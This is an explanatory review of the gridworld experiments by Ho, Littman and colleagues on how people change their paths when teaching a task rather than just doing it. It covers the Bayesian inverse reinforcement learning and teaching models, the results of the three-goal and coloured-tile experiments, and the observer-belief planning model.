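# Showing Versus Doing: Gridworld Experiments on How People Demonstrate a Task in Order to Teach It

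## Doing a task, showing a task, and inferring a reward from behaviour

Teaching by demonstration means performing a task so that someone watching can learn it. Parents teach children to tie their shoes this way, and engineers use human demonstrations to train robots and software. Since 2016, a small group of psychologists and computer scientists has studied this kind of teaching with a simple computer game. A person moves a marker across a board of tiles, either just to collect points or also to help a partner learn which tiles are good or bad.

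*Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) examines whether people behave differently when they are showing someone a task rather than just doing it, and whether a learner learns more as a result. In the paper's example, a person cooking chicken for dinner works as efficiently as possible while keeping the raw meat away from other food. A person cooking it in front of a complete novice may make a point of washing their hands in full view after touching the meat, so that the novice learns that raw chicken must not touch the other ingredients. The learner in the 2016 paper was a standard computer algorithm; later papers added human learners.

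The researchers split participants into two groups and told both groups the rewards. In the Do condition, they asked people only to complete the task. In the Show condition, they also told people that a partner would learn from watching them. Because both groups knew the rewards, a difference between their paths cannot come from what they knew about the task.

### Tiles, points and an imperfect player

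A gridworld is a small board of tiles on which an agent, human or artificial, moves one tile at a time. The reward function sets how many points each tile or tile colour is worth. In most of these experiments, the yellow goal tile earns 10 points and ends the round, white tiles earn nothing, and orange, purple and blue tiles each either earn nothing ("safe") or take away 2 points ("dangerous").

Computer scientists call such a game a Markov decision process. It consists of the positions the marker can occupy, the moves available at each position, a rule for where each move leads, a reward function, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The discount factor shrinks a reward for every move the agent must wait for it. With γ at 0.95, a 10-point goal counts as 8.57 points if the agent enters it on the fourth move and 7.74 if it does so on the sixth. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2018), in *Effectively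 Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations*, describe the discount factor as a preference for earlier rewards or for finishing quickly. It gives an agent a reason to take the shorter route even when steps carry no penalty.

From these ingredients a program can calculate, for every position s and every move a, a value Q(s, a): the discounted points an agent can expect if it makes that move and plays perfectly afterwards. A perfect player always takes the move with the highest value. People do not, so the models use softmax choice, a rule under which better moves are more likely but never certain. The probability of a move is

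$$P_{\text{do}}(a \mid s, R) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\lambda}}$$

where R is the reward function, the sum runs over all the moves available at s, and λ sets how strict the player is. Take a choice between just two moves, worth 8.57 and 7.74 points. At λ = 1 the player picks the better one 70% of the time. At λ = 0.1 the figure is above 99.9%, and at λ = 10 it is 52%, hardly better than a coin toss. (The 2016 paper labels λ an "inverse temperature", but it works as a temperature: higher values mean more random play.) Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2021), in *Communication in Action*, use a slightly looser rule, with a small extra probability that the player moves entirely at random.

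### Reading a reward from a path

An observer who sees the moves but not the points has to work backwards. Inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL, is the computation that does this: it finds the reward function that best explains the behaviour. What the observer sees is a demonstration, or trajectory, the full sequence of positions and moves. The probability that a player with reward function R produces trajectory j is the product of the softmax probabilities of its moves. Bayes' rule then converts this into a belief about the reward:

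$$P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j) = \frac{P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R)\,P(R)}{\sum_{R'} P_{\text{do}}(j \mid R')\,P(R')}$$

P(R) is the probability the observer assigns to each candidate reward before watching. Ho and colleagues (2016) make it equal for all candidates. The observer then raises or lowers each candidate's probability according to how well it would have predicted the moves.

Suppose two routes of equal length lead to the goal, one crossing an orange tile and the other staying on white, and the observer knows every reward except that of orange. With no discounting and λ set to 1, a player for whom orange is safe takes either route half the time, while a player who would lose 2 points on orange crosses it only about 12% of the time. An observer who starts out 50% confident that orange is safe should be 81% confident after watching the marker cross it. If the marker stays on white, that confidence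 drops only to 36%, because a player for whom orange is safe would also take the white route half the time. Crossing orange is therefore stronger evidence than avoiding it, although both routes are efficient if orange is safe.

The Bayesian form of IRL goes back to Ramachandran and Amir. According to *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), they showed in 2007 that a learner minimises its expected loss by planning for the average reward under its posterior beliefs. They approximated those beliefs by random sampling, because most problems have far too many possible reward functions to list. The coloured-tile grid has only eight, so a program can go through them all. Psychologists call the same inference from behaviour to reward inverse planning, and use it to model how people infer others' desires and intentions.

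All of this assumes that the player is only doing the task, because the softmax formula contains the rewards of the board and nothing about an audience. Ho and colleagues (2021) call an observer who makes this assumption literal. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the softmax demonstrator as a "common assumption", and *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses it as the standard model of an expert. In the 2026 paper, the learner can choose where the expert starts the next demonstration, but the model still treats the expert as someone who is only doing the task. If real demonstrators are trying to teach, a literal observer misreads some of what they do. When a teacher makes a detour for the observer's benefit, the observer takes it as a mistake or as a sign that the tiles along the way are harmless.

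### A teacher who anticipates the inference

For a model of the teacher, Ho and colleagues turned to research on how people teach concepts by example. In *A rational account of pedagogical reasoning*, Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths (2014) pointed out that most theories of learning treat examples as random, whereas a teacher selects them. Ho and colleagues illustrate the difference with a teacher who could convey "even numbers" with the examples 2, 2, 2 or 2, 18, 202. If somebody draws three times at random, with replacement, from the 101 even numbers up to 202, each list has the same chance of appearing in that order, about one in a million. But the second list teaches the concept much better. The concept "the number 2" always produces the first list and can never produce the second, so a learner who sees 2, 2, 2 will infer the wrong concept. Good examples have to fit the intended concept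 and also rule out other concepts.

Shafto and colleagues turned this into a formula in which the probability that the teacher chooses an example is proportional to the learner's belief in the right concept after seeing it, raised to a power α. They preferred this graded rule to always picking the single best example, because a teacher may be wrong about what the learner knows or assumes, and the strict rule works badly in that case.

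Their first experiment, the rectangle game, supports the idea. Eighteen students saw a series of rectangles on a board and marked two points inside or outside each one to help a learner guess where it lay. Inside points chosen at random would be spread evenly, but 87% of the students' inside points were in the corners, after an adjustment for area. Almost all the outside points were close to the rectangle's edge. Learners who believed that a teacher had chosen the points drew rectangles with those points in the corners, but learners who had picked the points themselves did not. The group of teachers was small, but their preference was very strong.

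Ho and colleagues (2016) put trajectories in the place of examples and reward functions in the place of concepts. A person who is showing the task picks trajectory j with probability

$$P_{\text{show}}(j \mid R) = \frac{P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{j'} P_{\text{obs}}(R \mid j')^{\alpha}}$$

At α = 0, the teacher picks each trajectory with equal probability. At α = 1, the probability of picking a trajectory is proportional to the belief it produces. As α grows, the teacher converges on the most informative trajectory.

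To compute this, the program first works out how a doer would play under each candidate reward function. It lists the trajectories, up to some maximum length, that at least one of those doers might plausibly produce, applies Bayes' rule to each, and raises the results to the power α. At the fork with the orange tile, suppose the teacher knows that orange is safe. An observer would believe this with 81% probability after seeing her cross orange, and with 36% probability after seeing her take the other route. She therefore crosses orange 69% of the time at α = 1 and 98% of the time at α = 5. A doer would cross it half the time, since both routes earn the same reward.

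When orange is dangerous, the same equation with α = 1 predicts that the teacher steps on the orange tile 23% of the time, about twice as often as a doer would, even though the step loses points and misleads the observer. This is partly because α = 1 constrains the teacher's choices only loosely, an effect that disappears at higher values. It is also because the equation has no term for the points the teacher loses. Lost points affect the teacher's choices only through what a doer would have done. In 2018 the group addressed this with a new model in which the teacher considers both points and the observer's beliefs when planning.

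The 2016 model also simplifies the theory of Shafto and colleagues, on which it is based. In that theory, the learner knows that the examples come from a helpful teacher, the teacher counts on this, and their expectations adjust to each other until they stop changing. The teacher in the 2016 model thinks only one step ahead and addresses a literal observer. An observer who assumes that the demonstrator is trying to teach, and interprets the path accordingly, is called pragmatic in the 2021 paper and "sophisticated" in the 2018 paper.

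### Why a grid, and why the lesson must carry over

On a grid, the researchers can measure the efficiency of every path and know the most efficient one before anybody plays, so they can calculate how far a detour departs from it. Nobody can measure the inefficiency of a slow, exaggerated demonstration of shoe-tying so exactly. The grid also lets the researchers test a rival explanation, that people who teach merely play more erratically. They can fit a softmax player with a high λ to the same paths and see whether it fits as well as the teaching model.

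The simplicity of gridworlds limits what the experiments can measure. Ho and colleagues (2021) observe that when people demonstrate in daily life, they slow down, exaggerate their motions, pause, and repeat the important parts. A trajectory on a grid records only positions and moves, so it captures repetition but not tempo or gesture. The experiments are therefore informative about what people choose to do when they teach, but hardly at all about how they do it.

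The design also requires the partner to play a different board from the one in the demonstration. If the board were the same, the best lesson would be an efficient run to the goal, which the partner could copy move for move for the full 10 points, and an experiment could not distinguish showing from doing. The main experiments therefore attach rewards to colours rather than places, and the partner has to apply the lesson to a new arrangement of tiles. Each of the three colours can be safe or dangerous, which gives eight possible reward functions. An efficient run may touch one safe colour or none, so a teacher can add information about the colours that such a run would leave the observer to guess.

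The first experiment in the 2016 paper does not fully meet this requirement. Its reward was a location on the board, so an observer could get most of the answer from where the marker stopped. This makes it a stringent test of whether people adjust their paths, but a poor test of whether the adjustment helps anybody. Ho and colleagues designed the coloured tiles for their second experiment so that how a person demonstrated the task would affect what a learner could find out.

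### Three papers, 2016 to 2021

*Showing versus Doing* appeared in the proceedings of the 2016 Neural Information Processing Systems conference, a leading venue for machine learning. Mark Ho, then at Brown University, wrote it with Michael Littman and James MacGlashan of Brown, Fiery Cushman of Harvard, and Joseph Austerweil of the University of Wisconsin-Madison. The paper contains the teaching equation, two experiments with sixty participants each, and a test in which an IRL algorithm learned from the participants' paths. The researchers recruited participants online for at least the first experiment.

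Ho and colleagues (2018) presented their follow-up at the annual conference of the Cognitive Science Society. They fitted the new model of the teacher to the coloured-tile demonstrations from 2016 and showed all 464 demonstrations to new participants, who judged which colours were safe.

The long account, *Communication in Action*, followed as a preprint in December 2020 and came out in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General* in 2021. It describes the two conference papers as preliminary versions of the same work, and all three include the coloured-tile demonstrations. Its new experiments involve a different kind of lesson, in which participants use tiles that sometimes move the marker two spaces forward and have to show a partner how reliably the tiles do so. The paper also applies the theory to three earlier studies of how infants and young children learn from adults' demonstrations.

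## Three possible goals: choosing the less ambiguous route

In the first experiment of *Showing versus Doing*, a learner had to find out only which of three squares, marked %, # and &, held the reward in each round. Ho and colleagues (2016) recruited sixty people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, and analysed the 59 participants with complete data. Everyone began with a practice block in which they had to find the reward without any hint of its location.

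The two groups then received different instructions. In the Do condition, the screen read "The reward is at location &" (or one of the other symbols), and participants earned a bonus based on how many correct goals they reached. In the Show condition, it read "Show your partner that the reward is at location &". Their bonus depended on the task performance of a randomly matched partner, who would see their moves but did not know where the reward was. All participants played the same nine rounds in the same order: %, &, #, &, %, #, %, #, &. The groups therefore differed in both their instructions and how they earned money. Ho and colleagues mention no penalty for extra moves in either group.

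### Equal length, unequal evidence

The & square lay above and to the right of the start, four moves away, and # lay in the lower right of the board. Going right then up to & was as short as going up then right, so a doer had no reason to prefer either route. But someone heading for # would also start by moving right, so more of the moves in the right-then-up route fit #. Up-then-right gives an observer better evidence that the goal is &, so the teaching equation favours it.

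The less ambiguous route to % entered it from above. The model predicts no difference between showing and doing for #, presumably because # sat between the other two goals and every short route to it led partly towards one of them.

Roboticists had studied a similar problem. In *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013) distinguished predictable motion, which an observer would expect given the goal, from legible motion, which lets the observer infer the goal, and found that the two can conflict. The gridworld agents in *Policy Regularization for Legible Behavior* (2022) behave much as the 2016 model predicts for a teacher. They move to a wall next to their goal and follow it, choosing the wall that makes their goal unambiguous.

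### A proof on six squares

The supplement to the 2016 paper proves the point for a board of two rows of three squares. The start is in the middle of the bottom row, goal X is in the top left corner, and goal Y is in the top right. The inner route to X goes up to the square between the goals, then left. The outer route goes left, then up. Steps carry no penalty, the discount factor is 0.99, and the proof considers only the four two-move paths that end at a goal.

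Let *a* and *b* be the probabilities that someone heading for X takes the outer and the inner route. Someone heading for Y may also end up at X by mistake; let *d* be the probability that she does so by the outer route and *c* the probability that she does so by the inner one. The proof assumes that all four are above zero, that *a* is at least as large as *b*, and that *c* is larger than *d*. It follows that *ac* > *bd*. Adding *ab* to both sides gives *a*(*b* + *c*) > *b*(*a* + *d*), and therefore

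$$\frac{a}{a+d} > \frac{b}{b+c}$$

For an observer who starts out undecided between X and Y, the left side is the belief in X after the outer route, and the right side is the same belief after the inner route. The teaching equation preserves the order of these two beliefs for any α above zero, so a teacher will take the outer route more often even if a doer takes the two equally often. The difference comes entirely from which route people heading for Y would take.

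To illustrate the size of the effect with invented numbers, suppose a doer heading for X takes each route to X with probability 0.42, while someone heading for Y ends up at X by the outer route with probability 0.04 and by the inner route with probability 0.12. The observer's belief that the goal is X is then 0.42 / 0.46 = 0.91 after the outer route and 0.42 / 0.54 = 0.78 after the inner one. A teacher with α = 5 takes the outer route about 69% of the time. At α = 1, which Ho and colleagues used to illustrate their predictions, she takes the outer route 46% of the time, takes the inner route 39% of the time, and goes to the wrong goal the remaining 15%.

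Ho and colleagues state their assumptions about *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* without deriving them. For a player who usually makes the best move and otherwise moves at random, *c* should exceed *d*, because someone heading for Y must make one mistake to reach X by the inner route and two to reach it by the outer route. The assumption is less secure for a softmax player, whose mistakes depend on how much reward they lose and on the other moves available at that square. If entering the wrong goal ends the round with no reward, players cannot walk into walls, the right goal is worth 10 points and λ is 2, a softmax player heading for Y would end up at X by the outer route nearly twice as often as by the inner one, though very rarely by either. The proof is sound when its assumptions hold, but some softmax players violate them.

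### Loops that cost nothing

More oddly, the model also predicts that when extra steps carry almost no penalty, a teacher should go back and repeat an informative move several times before finishing.

To see why, suppose (again with invented numbers) that someone heading for X is twice as likely as someone heading for Y to take a certain step forward, and that both are equally likely to take the step back. Each step forward then doubles the odds of X, and each step back leaves them unchanged. An observer who starts out 50% confident in X is 67% confident after one forward step, 80% after two and 89% after three. If someone heading for Y were twice as likely to take the step back, it would cancel the gain and looping would not help.

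A doer would hardly ever wander back and forth like this, whatever her goal. The path can still be strong evidence for one goal over another, because Bayes' rule compares how probable the path is under each goal, and one probability can be much larger than the other even when both are tiny. The teaching equation has no cost term, so only the program's limits on the length and improbability of paths stop the loops. For their main predictions in this experiment, Ho and colleagues set the maximum at four moves, just enough to reach the goal. They illustrate looping separately, for the goal %, and do not report how many loops these participants made.

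A planner that is penalized for each step can also loop if the penalty for the observer's uncertainty is large enough. In *Observer-Aware Probabilistic Planning Under Partial Observability* (2025), an artificial agent is penalized for every time step in which the observer is uncertain about its goal, and the observer can see only some of the squares. When the goal is far from the visible squares, the agent moves back and forth in view before taking a hidden path. In a smaller maze where the goal is close, it goes straight there, leaving the observer with some doubt.

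### What the participants did

Ho and colleagues counted how often each person entered & from the left and % from above, the less ambiguous ways in. Each goal had three rounds, so the highest possible score per goal was 3. Show participants averaged 1.82 and Do participants 1.05, or roughly 61% and 35% of rounds. An analysis of variance found that this difference was significant, F(1,57) = 16.17, p < .001.

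This analysis replaced an earlier one. A conference reviewer of Ho and colleagues' draft objected that it had too many separate tests, asked for a single analysis of variance, and doubted that such an analysis would show any effect of the instructions. The published analysis covers only % and &, the goals for which the model predicts an effect, and shows a clear effect.

People also chose the less ambiguous entrance more often when the goal was % (1.73) than when it was & (1.15; F(1,57) = 4.77, p < .05). A reviewer wondered about an effect of order, but both groups played the rounds in the same order, so order could not account for the difference between showing and doing. It is also an unlikely explanation for the difference between goals, because the % and & rounds were spread over the session in much the same way. A habit of making the sideways moves first would better explain that difference,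 since it brings the marker into % from above, which counts as showing, and into & from below, which does not. The interaction between goal and instructions was not significant (F(1,57) = 0.98, p = .32), so there is no evidence that teaching changed people's routes more for one goal than for the other.

Do participants scored 1.05, which is lower than expected. Half of the shortest routes to & enter it from the left, so someone choosing among them at random would score 1.5, and the model gives a doer no reason to avoid that side. The low score matters because a rival explanation is that people play more erratically when they teach. More random play would raise the score from 1.05 towards 1.5 without any intention to inform. It would not raise the score past 1.5, and the Show group scored 1.82, but that is slightly less than two of the paper's standard errors above 1.5. The result favours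 deliberate signalling without ruling out erratic play. Ho and colleagues did not fit competing models to these data, though they later did so for the coloured tiles.

The paper shows the model's two most probable paths beside the participants' paths, and they look very similar. This is weaker evidence than it seems because, as another reviewer pointed out, the other short routes, which zigzag through the middle of the board, may together be more probable under the doing model than the two shown.

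### Swerving towards the third goal

The model predicts no difference between Show and Do for #, but when Ho and colleagues looked at the paths, more of the Show participants seemed to zigzag. The researchers then defined a swerve as a path with more than one change of direction and counted the rounds in which each person made one. The averages were 0.83 for Show and 0.26 for Do (t(44.2) = 2.18, p = .03). The researchers suggest that participants may have swerved to signal that they were moving directly towards the goal, since the marker cannot move diagonally and a staircase is the closest path to a diagonal.

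That is plausible, but the result deserves much less weight than the one for & and %. The researchers chose what to count after seeing the paths, and a p-value of .03 is weak evidence when they might have noticed other patterns instead. Even in the Show group, people swerved in only about 28% of the # rounds. Careless play would also produce more turns than going straight along two sides of the board.

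### A signal the observer may not need

Both routes end with the marker on the goal, so an observer who has watched the whole path hardly needs the route to identify the goal. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that people choose disambiguating routes even though entering the goal makes this "seemingly unnecessary". A reviewer asked what the disambiguation was for and whether it had helped any partners. The paper reports no results for partners in this experiment, so it is unknown whether the less ambiguous route helped them.

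In the model, the route still matters because the observer allows for the possibility that the marker reached the wrong goal by mistake. That is why the observer in the example above is only 78% sure after the inner route. If players are careful, the outer route's advantage almost vanishes. Suppose someone heading for Y ends up at X with probability 0.001 by the outer route and 0.003 by the inner one, while a doer heading for X takes each route to X with probability 0.498. The observer is then more than 99% sure after either route, and a teacher with α = 5 takes the outer one only 50.5% of the time. The model can explain a preference as large as the one in the experiment only if the teacher expects the observer to suspect quite a lot of mistakes, or cares about very small gains in certainty. The researchers did not measure what participants thought their partner would assume.

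Participants may instead have pictured a partner who guesses while the marker is still moving, or who might miss the end. The first moves then matter a great deal, and going up at once rules out #. The 2016 model does not capture this benefit, because it scores only the belief an observer holds after the complete path. The instructions told participants only that a partner would see their responses, which left open how much of the path the partner would see before guessing. An experiment could test this idea by showing the partner only the first two moves and telling the demonstrator so in advance.

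People may also have wanted to make it obvious that they were demonstrating something. Ho and colleagues (2021) discuss demonstrators who "signal that they are signaling" to an observer who is unsure whether a lesson is under way. Swerving would fit this explanation. So would the main result, since Do participants took the less ambiguous route only about a third of the time, making it the more unusual choice. The experiment had no board on which the usual route was also the informative one, so it cannot separate a wish to inform from a wish to look deliberate.

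Habit may also play a part. Outside the laboratory, learners look away and misunderstand, so it is sensible to be clearer than necessary when doing so takes no extra effort. In this experiment the two routes to & were equally long, so it cannot show whether people would give up time or points to teach somebody.

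## Coloured tiles: how teaching changes the path

In the second experiment, teaching well often required a longer route than the task itself did. Ho and colleagues used the coloured-tile board, on which orange, purple and blue can each be safe or dangerous. They label each of the eight possible reward functions with three letters, in the order orange, purple, blue, using o for safe and x for dangerous, so xoo means that only orange is dangerous.

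This is Experiment 2 in the 2016 paper and Experiment 1a in Ho and colleagues (2021), which reports the same data with new analyses. Sixty people took part through Amazon Mechanical Turk. Two had missing data, which left 58, with 29 in each condition. Each demonstrated all eight reward functions once, giving 464 paths.

### Training, instructions and pay

Everyone first played eight pairs of practice rounds, one pair for each reward function, in an order that varied between participants. In the first round of each pair, they learnt which colours were safe by stepping on tiles and watching their points change. In the second, they had to apply what they had learnt to a new arrangement of tiles, without feedback. The 10 points for a practice round consisted of 5 for the goal tile and 5 for finishing.

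The practice matters for interpreting the results. The first round of each pair used the same board as the later demonstrations, so participants were already familiar with it. They had also done the partner's job by reaching the goal on an unfamiliar board using only what they knew about colours.

In the main rounds, the researchers told both groups which colours were safe. Players no longer saw the points for each move, though they could easily work them out. The Do group simply played for points. The researchers also told the Show group that another person would watch their moves, without being able to see their points, and then play a different board. The partner's winnings on that board would count towards the demonstrator's bonus.

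Each point was worth 2 cents, on top of a base payment of $1.00. Eight main rounds without a mistake earned 80 points, or $1.60, and every step onto a dangerous tile cost 4 cents. Show participants were paid for their own points as well as their partner's, whereas in the first experiment their bonus had depended only on the partner. Both groups therefore had the same financial reason to avoid dangerous tiles, which makes them easier to compare. In practice, the researchers paid each Show participant as if the partner had done as well as possible.

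### Detours that cost no points

The scoring did not discourage long paths. White tiles and safe coloured tiles earned zero points, and neither paper mentions a penalty for each step in this experiment. Someone who took forty moves over safe tiles before entering the goal would have earned the same 10 points as someone who went straight there. Ho and colleagues' draft had described the longer paths as "potentially suboptimal", but a reviewer objected that they earned the same return and so were not suboptimal.

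A detour still takes time and key presses, and an online worker on a fixed base payment has a reason to finish quickly. The models capture this with the discount factor, although a real player's bonus would have been the same whether they finished early or late.

Free detours make the experiment more sensitive to differences between the two groups. If each step had cost money, participants who knew how to teach might have kept to the short path to save a few cents, and the two groups would have looked alike. But the results cannot show how much people would give up in order to teach. The research group's later experiment with a different kind of tile does deduct a point for every step.

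### One board, two ways to cross it

On board xoo, a typical Do participant takes a short route to the goal. She avoids orange tiles and steps on purple or blue ones only if they are on her way. If she crosses a purple tile, an observer learns that purple is probably safe but learns very little about blue.

A typical Show participant goes out of her way to visit both purple and blue tiles, and tends to stay on coloured tiles even when she could move onto white ones. Where a purple tile borders a blue one, she may step back and forth between them several times before going to the goal. Ho and colleagues (2018) reproduce one path on this board in which the participant repeats certain moves in a particular sequence.

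All three habits give the observer more evidence about which colours are safe. Visiting the second safe colour tells the observer that it is safe too, which the short route does not. Staying on purple helps because, if purple were dangerous, the player would lose another 2 points on each further purple tile. Steps on white are less informative because white is safe under all eight reward functions, so a player may step on it for any number of reasons.

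The back-and-forth movement looks the strangest, but it works like the loops that the model predicted for the first experiment. In those loops, only the step forward gave information, and the step back did no harm. Alternating between purple and blue is more informative because every step adds evidence about one colour or the other.

### Variety, colour and repetition

Ho and colleagues turned the three habits into three measures. For variety they used entropy, which describes how evenly visits are spread over the colours. If *pᵢ* is the share of a path's coloured-tile visits that fall on colour *i*, its entropy in bits is

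$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

A path that visits purple four times and no other colour has an entropy of 0. Three visits to purple and one to blue give 0.81, two to each give 1, and an even split among three colours gives 1.58. Entropy depends only on the proportions of visits, so a longer path does not automatically score higher.

Average entropy was 0.50 in the Show group and 0.39 in the Do group (t(54.9) = 3.27, p < .01). The difference looks modest partly because four of the eight boards have at most one safe colour, and on those boards a player who avoids dangerous tiles has an entropy of 0 whatever route she takes. The highest possible average without stepping on dangerous tiles is 0.57 bits, which requires dividing visits equally among the safe colours on every board. The 2016 paper gives no unit. If its figures are in bits, the Show group was fairly close to that maximum. If they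 use natural logarithms, the maximum would be 0.40, and an average of 0.50 would mean that people had also stepped on dangerous colours.

The second measure is the share of a player's visits that fall on coloured tiles, counted from the first coloured tile onwards. It was 87% for Show and 82% for Do (t(55.6) = 3.14, p < .01). The draft had these two figures the other way round, and two reviewers noticed that they contradicted its text. The published paper swaps them, and the 2021 reanalysis supports the published direction.

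To measure repetition, the researchers counted how often players returned to a tile they had already visited. Show participants did so 1.38 times on average and Do participants 0.10 times (p < .01). This is by far the largest of the three differences relative to the Do figure, and also the most uneven across people. The published standard errors imply a standard deviation of about 1.2 in the Show group and 0.2 in the Do group. Some participants took more than 25 steps, so a minority of very thorough teachers may account for much of the Show average.

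The three tests are not independent. Suppose one path crosses a purple tile and continues over two white ones, while another goes purple, blue, purple, blue before the same two white tiles. The second path has higher entropy, a larger share of coloured tiles and two revisits, all because of a single decision to go back and forth. Together, the tests show that teaching changed people's paths, but they are weaker evidence that people used three separate techniques.

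The 2021 reanalysis used mixed-effects regression to account for differences between participants, who each contributed eight paths, and between boards, some of which led to more contact with colours than others. Show paths again had a larger proportion of coloured tiles (β = 2.59, SE = 0.47, p < .0001) and higher entropy (β = 0.16). The first coefficient is a difference in log odds from a logistic regression, so it multiplies the odds of a tile being coloured by about 13. If 30% of a Do participant's path were on coloured tiles, this would raise the share to about 85%.

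That effect is much bigger than the difference between 82% and 87%, but the newer measure covers the whole path, while the older one starts at the first coloured tile and so leaves out whether the player went to the colours at all. The entropy coefficient is also larger than the 0.11 difference between the 2016 averages. The demonstrations are the same, so the two papers must have computed or averaged entropy slightly differently.

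Careless play could also raise some of these scores. Someone who moves at random will touch more colours and revisit more tiles than someone who walks straight to the goal, but will also step on dangerous tiles and lose points. Ho and colleagues found no significant difference between the groups in total points won (p = .80), though this does not prove that the totals were equal. The extra moves therefore seem to have fallen mostly on safe tiles, as they should if people chose them to inform. The 2021 paper calls this "targeted variability". Stronger evidence against carelessness comes from the group's model comparisons, in which a model of a teacher explains the Show paths better than a model of even a very erratic doer.

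The equal totals are also evidence against Show participants re-enacting their practice rounds, in which they had explored the same board to learn which colours lost them points. Re-enacting that exploration would have taken them onto dangerous tiles too.

### Why danger is harder to teach

The partner saw the moves but not the points, so a teacher could not show that orange was bad by stepping on it. She would have lost 4 cents, and a partner who assumed she was playing for points would have concluded that orange was safe. She could only avoid orange, preferably in places where someone who thought it harmless would have walked across it.

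Avoiding a colour is usually weak evidence that it is dangerous. At the earlier fork with two equally long routes, one crossing made the observer 81% confident that orange was safe. He would have to see the marker avoid orange at three such forks to be as sure that it was dangerous. This imbalance would remain even if the player never made mistakes. One crossing would then prove that orange was safe, but one avoidance would still leave a one-in-three chance that it was, because a player for whom orange is safe takes the white route half the time.

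The evidence becomes much stronger when avoiding the colour takes extra moves. Suppose the route through orange crosses it on the second move and reaches the goal on the fourth, while the white route takes six moves, with γ = 0.95 and λ = 0.1. A doer then takes the white route about once in 4,000 rounds if orange is safe, but almost every time if it is dangerous. An observer who sees her take the white route can be more than 99.9% sure that orange is dangerous.

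How well anyone can show danger therefore depends on whether the dangerous tiles block the short way to the goal, and the demonstrators did not control the layout. When the tiles block that route, a person who is only doing the task also goes round them, and her path is just as informative about the danger. A teacher can add more by visiting safe colours that a doer would ignore.

For this reason, some reward functions are harder to show than others. A teacher can walk over all three colours on board ooo, but she can use only white tiles on board xxx, so her path there will look much like a careful doer's. With one fork of the first kind for each colour, an observer who initially considers all eight reward functions equally likely would be 53% sure of ooo after seeing the marker cross all three colours, but only 26% sure of xxx after seeing it avoid all three. Over the eight rounds, each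 participant had to convey twelve safe colours and twelve dangerous ones, so they had to teach half of the colours by avoiding them.

On the mixed boards, visiting the safe colours thoroughly may also help an observer identify the dangerous ones. If the marker lingers on purple and blue and never touches orange, an observer who knows he is being taught can infer that orange is dangerous, because a teacher would have included it if it were safe. An observer who thinks the player is only doing the task can infer this only from places where the player avoided orange even though it would have been a sensible route.

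The later data are consistent with large differences between boards. Ho and colleagues (2018) had new participants judge the colours from these demonstrations, and accuracy varied more between reward functions (a standard deviation of 0.92 in log odds) than between demonstrators (0.33). Those figures pool Do and Show paths, so they reflect both how much each board reveals in ordinary play and how hard it is to teach.

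## Why teachers take detours: planning over an observer's beliefs

The 2016 teaching equation correctly predicts that teachers will visit extra colours and go back and forth between them. But it ranks whole paths on a finite list, a method poorly suited to very long paths and to accounting for the points a teacher gives up.

With four moves available on each tile, there are up to 16,384 sequences of seven moves, about 4 million of eleven, and about a million billion of twenty-five, so the program needs a maximum sequence length. When Ho and colleagues fitted the equation to the coloured-tile paths in 2016, the best-fitting maximum was between 7 and 11 moves, although some participants took more than 25.

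Scoring the longer paths required converting the ranked list into a table with a probability for each move on each tile. These probabilities don't depend on the teacher's earlier moves, so a teacher on a purple tile beside a blue one is as likely to step onto the blue tile on her fifth visit as on her first, even though the observer has much less to learn from the fifth. The equation also leaves out the points the teacher loses by teaching.

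### Adding the observer's belief to the board

In the model that Ho and colleagues introduced in 2018, the teacher plans move by move and keeps track of what the observer believes.

A player who is only doing the task can plan from the marker's position alone. In the new model, a situation consists of both the position and the observer's current belief, which is a probability for each of the eight reward functions. Being on a purple tile when the observer knows nothing about purple is therefore a different situation from being on the same tile when he is almost sure purple is safe.

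Each move changes both parts. The position changes according to the rules of the board. The belief changes according to Bayes' rule, on the assumption that the observer thinks the player is only doing the task. The teacher's reward for the move is

$$r^{\text{show}}_t = r_t + \kappa\,[\,b_{t+1}(R) - b_t(R)\,]$$

where *r* is the number of points the move earns on the board, and *b*(*R*) is the probability the observer assigns to the true reward function, before the move (*t*) and after it (*t* + 1). The weight κ (kappa) sets how many points a given rise in that belief is worth to the teacher. The 2021 paper uses the letter β for it.

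The program then calculates the value of every move in every situation, much as it would for a doer, and the teacher chooses among the moves by softmax. Ho and colleagues call this an observer-belief Markov decision process. Belief-directed planning means choosing moves both for their points and for what they will make an observer believe. If κ is zero, the belief term disappears, leaving instrumental planning, in which the player cares only about points.

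This model resembles a standard planning method for robots that are unsure of their surroundings. That method treats the robot's own beliefs as part of the situation, whereas here the teacher knows the rewards and the beliefs are the observer's.

Without discounting, the belief terms for a path of *T* moves add up to something simple:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \kappa\,[\,b_{t+1}(R) - b_t(R)\,] = \kappa\,[\,b_T(R) - b_0(R)\,]$$

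Every belief between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once, so they all cancel. A teacher therefore gains nothing by confusing the observer and then correcting him. Repeating a move helps only if it leaves the observer more confident of the truth at the end. Since the observer starts with a one in eight belief in the truth, the whole lesson can add at most 0.875κ points. With discounting, a rise in belief is worth more the sooner it comes, so the teacher has a reason to be informative early in the path.

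### Variety before repetition

Suppose all three colours are safe. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume that a player steps on a given colour with probability 0.5 if it is safe and 0.1 if it is dangerous, wherever the tile lies. These numbers are invented, and in the actual model the probabilities depend on the layout.

| Steps the observer has seen | Belief that all three colours are safe | Gain from the last step |
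|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | – |
| Orange | 0.208 | 0.083 |
| Orange, orange | 0.240 | 0.032 |
| Orange, purple | 0.347 | 0.139 |
| Orange, purple, blue | 0.579 | 0.231 |
| Orange, purple, blue, orange | 0.668 | 0.089 |

After one orange step, a purple step adds more than four times as much to the observer's belief in the true reward as another orange step would. The first orange step raises his confidence that orange is safe from 50% to 83%, and a second raises it only to 96%. He learns nothing about purple or blue from orange steps, so even a hundred of them could not raise his belief in the true reward above 25%.

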